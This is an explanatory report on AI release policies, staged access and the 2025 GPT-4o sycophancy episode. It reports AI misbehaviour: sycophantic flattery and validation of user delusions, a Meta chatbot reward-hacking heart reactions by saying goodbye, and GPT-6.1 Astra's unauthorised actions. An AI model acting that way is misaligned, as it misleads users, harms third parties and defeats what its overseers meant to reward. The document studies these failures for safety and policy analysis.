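The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI has committed to testing its models, writing the reports and having sufficient safeguards before it releases a model rated High, but its leaders decide which safeguards are sufficient. Independent testing takes place only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

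OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm when attackers can use another. OpenAI included the requirement to remain more protective to prevent a race to weaken safeguards, but several companies could still each lower theirs a little in response to the others.

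Anthropic gave itself more freedom in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions relied on fixed safety levels and included a promise to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise, arguing that the world could end up less safe if a careful company paused while less careful ones continued. It still expects to be more cautious when it has a significant lead over its competitors, and it plans to at least match strong safety measures that they adopt.

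Anthropic has replaced the fixed levels with a requirement to analyse the risks and publish its reasoning. It describes the first Risk Report under version 3 as an evaluation of how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their abilities and the measures it has taken. Outsiders can criticise a published report, and the report can address dangers that a fixed threshold missed. But no particular test result automatically stops a release. Version 3 mainly requires Anthropic to explain its decisions, while OpenAI's framework at least names a level at which OpenAI must not release a model without sufficient safeguards.

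The blogger thezvi doubts that either kind of commitment has much force. He points out that the leading companies already test their models before release, but that testing matters only if a bad result has consequences. He also fears that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the rules without taking them seriously. He is right that nobody outside these companies could have used the policies to stop a release. But OpenAI and Anthropic still held back several models in 2026, so how they used their discretion matters as much as the policies.

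### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had trained a model of its new Mythos class by February 2026. On 7 April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. They could use it to look for weaknesses in software and fix them before attackers had a similar model. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with stronger safeguards.

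Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later used this delay to defend the company. In October Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI policy, accused Anthropic of trying to win a race to superintelligence while presenting itself as a safety organisation. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that he said had cost the company money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months.

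凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports that Anthropic held back Mythos for four months because its protections against misuse for hacking weren't ready. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, also said the delay gave many companies time to prepare for AI with strong hacking abilities.

During the first part of the four months, from February until 7 April, Anthropic had time to test Mythos Preview and prepare its safeguards, but the selected outside defenders did not yet have access to it. They then had nine weeks to use it to fix their own software before the public got Fable 5.

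In June, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5, the version without Fable's safeguards, from public release because it judged the cyber risk too great, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The US government soon restricted Fable 5 as well, which led to its suspension, but Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) states that the safeguards of the restricted Mythos 5.1 allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

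Trusted access began as a stage before public release. With Mythos 5 and its successors, it became a separate service that continues after the public version comes out. This lets defenders keep abilities that would be too dangerous to give everyone, but it also means some functions may never reach the public.

### GPT-5.6 and the government review

In the week before Fable 5's launch, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the US government new models 30 days before their general release, so that it could test them for dangers. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the order divided the testing among several security organisations, including the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

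On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved partners. OpenAI objected to the review process but complied, and on 9 July it opened the model to everyone. The restricted stage lasted 13 days, less than half of the maximum review period.

There is a good case for such reviews, because a company that has spent heavily on a model has an incentive to find it safe, and a security agency may know about threats that the company doesn't. A month is enough to check whether a model can break into certain kinds of system, but it is a short time to study how the model will affect society.

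A month is a long delay for an AI company. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei considers even six weeks substantial, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A review can also give officials influence over which companies get a valuable product first, and they may use that influence for more than security. Clear criteria and a firm deadline would reduce this problem and make the result more useful to the public, who learn little about a model's safety from knowing only that 13 days have passed.

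### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI identified Astra as its first model at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers.

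In 2025 OpenAI had promised only that, if a model reached the Critical threshold, it would halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it had expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI could therefore restrict some functions and still release the model less than four weeks after its August warning, although a reader of the table of thresholds might have expected a Critical finding to prevent the release. This use of staging is defensible if the restrictions work, but it relies heavily on the public version's refusals, because people can now try to get around them on a model that OpenAI considers dangerous in a new way.

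OpenAI, by contrast, halted the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

Trusted access would not have solved the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. The worry was that the model would do things its users hadn't authorised, which could happen to well-meaning users too. OpenAI could reduce the danger from malicious users of the earlier GPT-6 Astra by limiting who had its strongest functions. A small group of outside testers might have found more examples of GPT-6.1 Astra acting without authorisation, but the testing would have put their computers and customers at risk.

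OpenAI put GPT-6.2 into ChatGPT on 23 November, according to HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*, a Japanese news summary. That was eight weeks after it halted GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving one version didn't stop OpenAI from releasing new models for long, but the version number doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed the fault or avoided it by building a different model.

Some employees thought more caution was necessary. The day after GPT-6.2 appeared, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources thought AI's power was dangerously outpacing people's ability to control it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that researchers had not found reliable ways to control the behaviour of unreleased models in internal tests. Some employees thought the companies could still solve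 these problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Because these views come from anonymous people close to the work, they are better evidence of serious disagreement inside the companies than of how dangerous any particular model is.

### Anthropic's two delays in November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was holding back new frontier models from general release and delaying the training of its next model. The two decisions concern different models and have different purposes.

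Anthropic has held back from general release models that it might otherwise have launched. Amodei wrote that the company would wait until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Amodei gave no end date. He also said that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

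In the other decision, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next frontier Claude model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to protect its model weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour agrees with human intentions and values. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

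Several reports treated Anthropic's release delay and its training delay as one event. Johnson wrote that Anthropic was delaying a model's public release to gain six weeks for stronger safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, began with a delayed release and then described the delay in training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* treated the two delays separately.

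Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January at the earliest. The models it is holding back could come out before or after that, depending on the classifiers. A reader of the merged accounts might mistake January for a release date.

The hold doesn't affect models that people can already use. Anthropic's *Announcements* dates the launch of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's essay, and Rojas confirmed on 3 December that the current models remained available. By early December, no one had reported that the hold had ended. Amodei said only that it had begun "recently", so outsiders can't tell how long the affected models have been ready or how many there are.

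Amodei described the delays to both outside release and internal use as costly, which is plausible because Anthropic can't charge the public for a model it hasn't released. Investors didn't seem alarmed, though. Nolan reports that shares in Anthropic, which had gone public less than two weeks earlier, rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading doesn't show that caution is profitable, particularly as rumours were circulating that weekend about an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

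The hold is an example of discretion leading to caution. No fixed threshold in Anthropic's policy required it to wait, but its staff judged the classifiers inadequate and it stopped some launches. Anthropic can also end the hold whenever it judges the classifiers good enough. Amodei accepts that the public shouldn't have to rely on Anthropic's judgement, and he wants a law that would let regulators block both the commercial release and the internal use of models with unacceptable risks.

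Anthropic has also begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They come from organisations such as METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, and Johnson writes that they have "employee-like access". thezvi praises the commitment but thinks evaluators are getting less access than it implied, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets. Even evaluators with full access could only warn people, unless a company or the law gave them the power to stop a release.

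### How much time a restricted stage can buy

A restricted stage gives defenders a head start only until attackers can use a similarly capable model. Attackers might use a rival's hosted model, but they have far more freedom once an open-weight model is equally capable.

In 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The restricted stages of 2026 compare with these estimates as follows:

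| Release | Restricted stage | Length | Share of a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, until Fable 5 | 7 April to 9 June | 63 days | About half |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days | About a tenth |
| Strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra | From September | Open-ended | Possibly all of it |

If open-weight models were four to seven months behind Mythos Preview, they would have caught up with its hacking abilities between early August and early November. Defenders had the model to themselves until 9 June. For the next two to five months, the public could use Fable 5, whose safeguards had to stop attackers from using it for hacking. After that, an attacker could avoid those safeguards by using an open-weight model.

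These dates are rough and could easily be off by a few months in either direction. An average lag doesn't show when open-weight models will acquire a particular dangerous skill, and a model that does well on tests may be less useful in a real attack. Large open-weight models also need expensive hardware, so a well-funded criminal group could use them sooner than a teenager with a laptop.

Amodei is more optimistic, and Mathur reports his view that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. His estimate covers Chinese models rather than open-weight models, and the two groups only partly overlap. He was also arguing that American companies have room to slow down, which is easier to argue if their lead is longer. The estimates from Epoch AI and the AI Security Institute are more relevant to how soon attackers could have a model without its developer's controls.

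Whether a restricted stage is long enough also depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws and install the repairs. Suppose a software company uses a restricted model to find a serious flaw on day 10 and sends its customers a repair on day 40, but a small hospital doesn't install it until day 130. If the restricted stage lasted 63 days, the company would finish the repair in time, but the hospital would remain vulnerable for 67 days after the stage ended. GPT-5.6's restricted stage would have ended before the company finished the repair.

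AI Futures Notes considers a strategy that could give defenders a longer advantage. A company would release a model to the public only when it was no more capable than those already public, and would give defenders its better models in the meantime. Anthropic did something similar with its first Claude chatbot. The strategy would require discipline, because each company would have to hold back its best model while competitors earned money from theirs.

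AI Futures Notes also gives a reason to be wary of long delays. The worst misuse may eventually come from technologies invented by far more capable AI systems. In that case, repairing today's software may matter less than how well society handles the arrival of those systems. During a long delay, people who have only used weaker public models may not realise how quickly AI is advancing inside the companies, and may not demand suitable rules in time. This argument is stronger for a year-long delay than for GPT-5.6's 13-day delay.

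Keeping a model inside the company also has risks. Outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access, but it could still act without authorisation, or somebody could steal its weights. In August, Anthropic described a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it planned to use only internally, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't automatically make it safe, Business Today reports. A restricted stage protects the public only if the company handles the model carefully during it.

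### Whether vetting favours large American firms

Critics of trusted access complain that it mostly helps large American companies. AI companies can more easily vet organisations they already do business with, and large firms have the lawyers and security staff to meet their conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, and the US government influenced who had access to GPT-5.6. A small hospital in Kenya may face the same criminals as a New York bank but be much less likely to get a restricted model.

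Companies sometimes refuse customers explicitly because of their nationality. Constantin reports that the decisions Amodei listed in October included turning away firms under Chinese control. Anthropic presents this as a security measure, and the concern is reasonable where a government could force a firm to hand over what it learns. But the same reasoning could lead other countries to distrust American firms, and gives them a reason to build or download models that no American company controls.

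The usual reason for giving large firms early access is that they protect many people besides themselves. If the maker of a popular operating system uses the model to find and repair a flaw, a hospital in Kenya benefits when it installs the update, even without access to the model. Giving 20 such companies early access may protect more people than giving it to 2,000 hospitals, most of which couldn't repair the software. A small group is also easier to watch, and every additional member is another possible source of a leak.

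This is a good answer for companies that make widely used software. It is weaker for a bank that uses the model only to secure its own systems, because its competitors and their customers gain little. It also doesn't help people who depend on free software maintained by a few volunteers, unless the company gives those volunteers early access too. Early access can also bring advantages unrelated to security, such as building a product before anyone else. Over 13 days that advantage is probably small, but it grows if restricted access becomes permanent. Business Today mentions that the companies are considering offering their most advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

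A developer could address much of the complaint without giving the model to many more people. It could itself run the model on important free software and send the results to the volunteers who maintain that software. It could also reserve places for defenders outside the United States and publish the conditions for joining. The Kenyan hospital would still have to wait for updates, but flaws in its software would be less likely to go unrepaired just because no large American company makes it.

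## How user feedback changes a model after release

After releasing a model, a company learns from what users click, how often they return and what they complain about. It can use this information to fix faults or to train the model to produce more of what people seem to like. OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly on users' ratings. The update was sycophantic, and OpenAI soon withdrew it.

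### What a company can learn from use

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Some occasionally show two answers side by side and ask which the user prefers. Companies also measure how long people stay and whether they come back. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a model to randomly chosen groups of users and compares these figures. Automated monitoring can count how often conversations set off content filters, and people may report abuse that the filters missed. Complaints to customer support are rarer than clicks, but users can explain in them what went wrong.

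All of these signals can mislead. A person may return to a chatbot every night because it is useful or because she is lonely. Few people give ratings, and those who do may not be typical. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users of Meta's chatbot, who can put a heart on an answer, did so for only about 0.1% of messages. The hearts were concentrated in recommendations, personal writing and conversations where people were bonding with the chatbot, and users often gave them when saying goodbye.

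OpenAI also trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Even if users have opted out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation when they rate an answer in it. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when a user rates an answer, though it doesn't train on chats held in its incognito mode. OpenAI excludes business customers' data from training by default, but they can choose to share it. The conversations a company learns from may therefore reflect private users more than businesses.

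### From a signal to a change

A company can respond to a signal by fixing a bug, adding a test, rewriting the model's instructions or training it further. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and its account of the GPT-4o update give examples:

| What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|
| Users seemed to prefer faster answers (January 2026) | Shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on each question |
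| The change had accidentally shortened a setting meant for longer reasoning | Restored that setting on 4 February |
| Content flags rose after an update to its o4-mini model (June 2025) | Rolled the update back in less than a week |
| No test required for launch had measured sycophancy (April 2025) | Began adding such tests to its launch process |

Changing a model's instructions is usually the quickest way to alter its behaviour. The provider puts these instructions in the system prompt, a hidden text that precedes every conversation, and can rewrite them without changing the model's weights. OpenAI did this in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Further training changes the weights, so it can alter behaviour more thoroughly, but it can also have unintended effects. A new test may prevent the same fault in the next model, but it doesn't improve the current one.

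On 3 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, which it said reflected user feedback about tone and had fewer unnecessary caveats. Thirteen days later it updated the model to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of answers. OpenAI seldom says in its notes whether it made such a change by training the model or by giving it instructions, so outsiders often can't tell how the company applied user feedback.

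### How training on feedback works

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI usually trains a model after it has learned to predict text. The company first fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers written by people or by other models. It then begins reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and the company scores them. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats with new prompts.

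People can't score every answer in a process this large. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score that people would give. One reward model might predict whether an expert would find an answer helpful, while another predicts whether a user would click thumbs-up. A company that uses both has to decide how much each one matters. In the simplest case it adds them:

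R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂

Here R₁ and R₂ are the two scores, w₁ and w₂ are the weights the developer assigns to them (not the model's internal weights), and R is the total that training is designed to increase.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her first novel is ready to send to publishers. The chatbot could answer frankly that the writing is good but the first hundred pages are slow and she should cut them, or it could flatter her by calling the novel brilliant and telling her to send it today. Expert reviewers would give the frank answer a quality score (R₁) of 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The predicted chance of a thumbs-up (R₂) is 0.4 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one.

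| Weight on quality (w₁) | Weight on thumbs-up (w₂) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

With no weight on the thumbs-up term, the frank answer scores much higher than the flattering one. It still scores higher at a weight of 0.2, but the flattering answer scores higher at 0.4. The ranking reverses once the thumbs-up term has more than about 29% of the total weight. The reviewers' opinions of both answers stay the same, and the reversal doesn't require anyone at the company to want flattery. After many such comparisons, the model would tend to praise other people's novels too, and perhaps also their business plans.

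### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han and colleagues tested training on user feedback with Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart, and then trained three versions of a Llama model. All three training runs gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta used separate prompts for each goal, so the weights controlled how hard training pushed towards each goal, rather than how three scores for the same answer were added up.

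In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version that gave hearts a middle weight in training got 9.7% more hearts than the version trained without them, and the version with the highest weight got 28% more. Because hearts are so rare, the larger increase was only from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by about 4% for the middle-weight version and 16% for the highest-weight version. Safety scores also fell somewhat.

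Models trained on users' heart reactions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The most heavily trained version also began to say goodbye when the user wasn't ending the conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people often gave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The model learned to say goodbye even without a pleasant conversation before it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure.

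Meta's heart predictor was very accurate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those versions produced. Meta could use it to predict which model people would react to most warmly, but not to judge whether that reaction was deserved. The predictor also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since users seldom send a heart when the chatbot refuses a request.

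### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and by April 2025 had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (information from a person's earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

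OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. This is the mechanism in the example of the novel, although OpenAI didn't publish its weights. It also didn't compare the update with a version trained without the ratings, so it's unclear how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

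Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, including those for behaviour. Users in a small A/B test also seemed to like the model. But some of the company's expert testers, who try each model by hand, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about the change in the model's tone and style.

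OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, but a flattering model mainly endangers people who mean no harm. The company gave more weight to good metrics than to a few people's unease and went ahead with the launch.

The *New York Times* later gave a less flattering account of the same decision. According to *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's investigation, a version called "HH" internally won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, but managers approved it to prioritise engagement. That warning contradicts OpenAI's claim that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both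 accounts, though, staff had doubts, and favourable results from users outweighed them.

OpenAI started releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It expected people to notice little difference and didn't announce the update in advance. Users soon posted many examples of ChatGPT's overeager tone on social media, Fortune (2025) reported. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, cited a Reddit post by someone who had described a deliberately absurd business idea to ChatGPT. ChatGPT called the idea genius and encouraged the person to invest $30,000.

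By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used the product each week, and the update had been fully in place for about three days before the rollback began.

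### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception and personality, could block a launch even when the evidence was hard to measure and A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It would announce even minor updates and list their known limitations. In its first account, it said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

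Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's longer account to a good report on a computer outage, but for a fault in a chatbot's personality. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting test results overrule its expert testers. He was also surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in this way for the first time, after collecting them for years. He may have misread OpenAI, since it described the signal as additional and had said in its earlier post that it used such ratings to teach its models.

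The promises addressed the right weakness, but OpenAI could still misjudge how warm a model should be. After it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained that the model was cold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that OpenAI then made it friendlier, with more phrases such as "good question". OpenAI said its internal tests, which now checked for the flattery it had missed in April, showed no increase. Many people had liked GPT-4o's manner, which was also one reason OpenAI had trouble retiring that model.

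OpenAI has also changed its Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave. In October 2025 it added guidance for models to acknowledge the feelings of people who show signs of delusion or mania without reinforcing false beliefs. In August 2026 it clarified what a model should do when a question rests on a false or unsupported assumption. These rules don't guarantee good behaviour, since earlier rules already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update.

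### Did the feedback loop work?

On one reading of the episode, iterative deployment worked as intended. OpenAI's tests had missed a fault, users exposed it, and OpenAI fixed it within days. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion, writing that real use helps it notice subtle changes in tone that its tests don't catch.

The April rollback was impressively fast, and the later rollback of o4-mini was also quick. But the April case is weaker evidence for iterative deployment than it first appears, because some of OpenAI's testers had noticed that something was wrong before the public did. OpenAI could have investigated their concerns for another week without exposing anyone outside the company to the model, but it had no rule for acting on concerns it couldn't measure.

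Judging by clicks and usage, users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the flattering version of the model, but after launch users wrote complaints condemning it. An average rating can hide strong objections from a minority, and people may enjoy a compliment without realising that the chatbot gives everyone the same one. This became easier to notice when users could see each other's conversations on social media.

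The rollback also probably did not remove the fault. According to The Decoder, the restored March version had its own problem with sycophancy. Sam Altman had been receiving emails since March 2025 from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody had before, and in some conversations ChatGPT was validating users' delusions. The *New York Times* found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases make it unlikely that the problem was limited to a few days in April, though they don't show that the April update caused the crises or that the people would otherwise have been well. Public complaints may reveal a sudden change more reliably than a fault that people have got used to.

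Sanmi Koyejo, who studies trustworthy AI at Stanford University, told Fortune that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. His view fits the other reading of the episode, that user feedback helped cause the fault. Restoring an older model doesn't help much if the company then trains the next one on the same kind of user approval.

### Whether people benefit from what they approve of

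The best evidence on this comes from experiments on personal advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed what users had done about 50% more often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes one in which somebody had left rubbish hanging on a tree because a park had no bins. Reddit users thought he should have taken it home, but GPT-4o praised his intention to clean up.

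Cheng and colleagues then tested how this kind of answer affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a conflict, imagined themselves in it, and then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the human verdict against them. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers made the chatbot sycophantic for some participants and not for others.

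| Effect of the sycophantic version compared with the other | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answer's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. If a company had run this experiment as an A/B test, it would have released the version that made people less willing to apologise.

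The effects in the real conflicts are a better guide to ordinary use than the larger effects in the imagined ones, but they also have limits. The researchers asked people what they intended to do straight after the conversation and did not check later whether they had apologised. They also compared two chatbots without including a group that received no advice, so some of the difference may come from the franker chatbot making people more willing to apologise. Still, the experiments show clearly that people can prefer an answer that makes them less fair to somebody else. The other person in the argument, who bears some of the harm, doesn't get to rate the answer. In an interview with KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), the computer scientist Ishtiaque Ahmed, who was not involved in the research, compared the effect to the personalised feedback loops of social media.

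Ratings from real users show the same pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

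In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, even when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when people had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their values, often because they had already expressed regret. Someone who regrets sending her sister an angry message that Claude wrote may return to complain, but a man whom Claude has convinced that his neighbours are spying on him has no reason to click thumbs-down, because he thinks Claude was right.

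This evidence is less direct than an experiment. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and the researchers couldn't know how the same person would have rated a different answer. People who give ratings may also differ from other users.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who felt manipulated by a chatbot's flattery, so they stopped having personal conversations with it and used it only for practical tasks. If many people do this, ratings of personal conversations will increasingly come from users who enjoy the flattery.

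### How strongly human choices reward flattery

Well before the GPT-4o update, researchers had suspected that human ratings cause sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed human preference data and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people would choose.

More recent research suggests that the effect is smaller and less uniform. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in a collection from paid workers, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on anonymous models, and only 1.5 points in a collection from annotators in five countries. In many cases the two answers were equally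 agreeable.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model should agree with a user who is right, such as one who says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Much of the preference for agreement appeared when the user was right, which weakens the claim that people simply reward flattery.

The results are less reassuring for personal advice. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the preference for the more agreeable answer rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but was slightly negative in the five-country collection. Chatbot Arena is probably closer to the thumbs buttons in a consumer app, since its voters are ordinary users choosing what they like. This difference suggests a company can reduce the problem by changing whom it asks and what it asks them to judge, although the collections also contained different conversations, which may explain some of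 the difference.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar difference between raw ratings and a more carefully built reward. They used 360 invented conversations, designed to tempt Claude into giving harmful guidance, to test a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answer this model scored highest did not much change how often Claude gave such guidance. This fits OpenAI's explanation that its main reward signal had restrained sycophancy until user ratings and other changes weakened it. But a reward that neither favours nor penalises flattery won't remove flattery the model has already learned.

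Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that might lead an AI judge to favour agreement with the user. They trained a small model with scoring instructions that emphasised these values and compared it with one trained under instructions that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the first model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The effect was modest, even though the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it.

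Personalisation had a larger effect. Putting a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. OpenAI had also noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A company that tests its model only in conversations with no user history could therefore approve it as frank enough, while people who have used it for months get more agreeable answers.

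## What a limited release can and cannot reveal

The sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update was common enough for some testers to sense it before launch, even though users in the A/B test liked the model. Many faults are much rarer, so a company may release a model to a few thousand people, find nothing wrong, and then discover a serious fault within hours of opening it to everyone. The faults a limited release can reveal depend on how many conversations it includes, who has them, how long they last and whether anyone notices when one goes wrong.

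### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose a fault occurs in any one conversation with probability p, and that conversations don't affect each other. The chance that one conversation avoids the fault is 1 − p, and the chance that n conversations all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of a medicine in one of every million conversations, a trial of 200,000 conversations has only an 18% chance of including even one such error. If the company then opens the chatbot to 1.2 billion people who each have one conversation a week, the error will occur about 1,200 times a week.

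A company that has seen no cases of a fault can still put an upper limit on how common it might be. If the fault occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200,000 clean conversations, the company can be 95% confident that the fault occurs in fewer than 15 conversations per million. With 1.2 billion conversations a week, that still allows up to 18,000 cases a week.

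| Conversations in the trial | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 fault | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 fault | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000,000 fault | 95% upper bound if none appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% | 300 per million |
| 200,000 | Over 99% | 86% | 18% | 15 per million |
| 3 million | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% | 1 per million |

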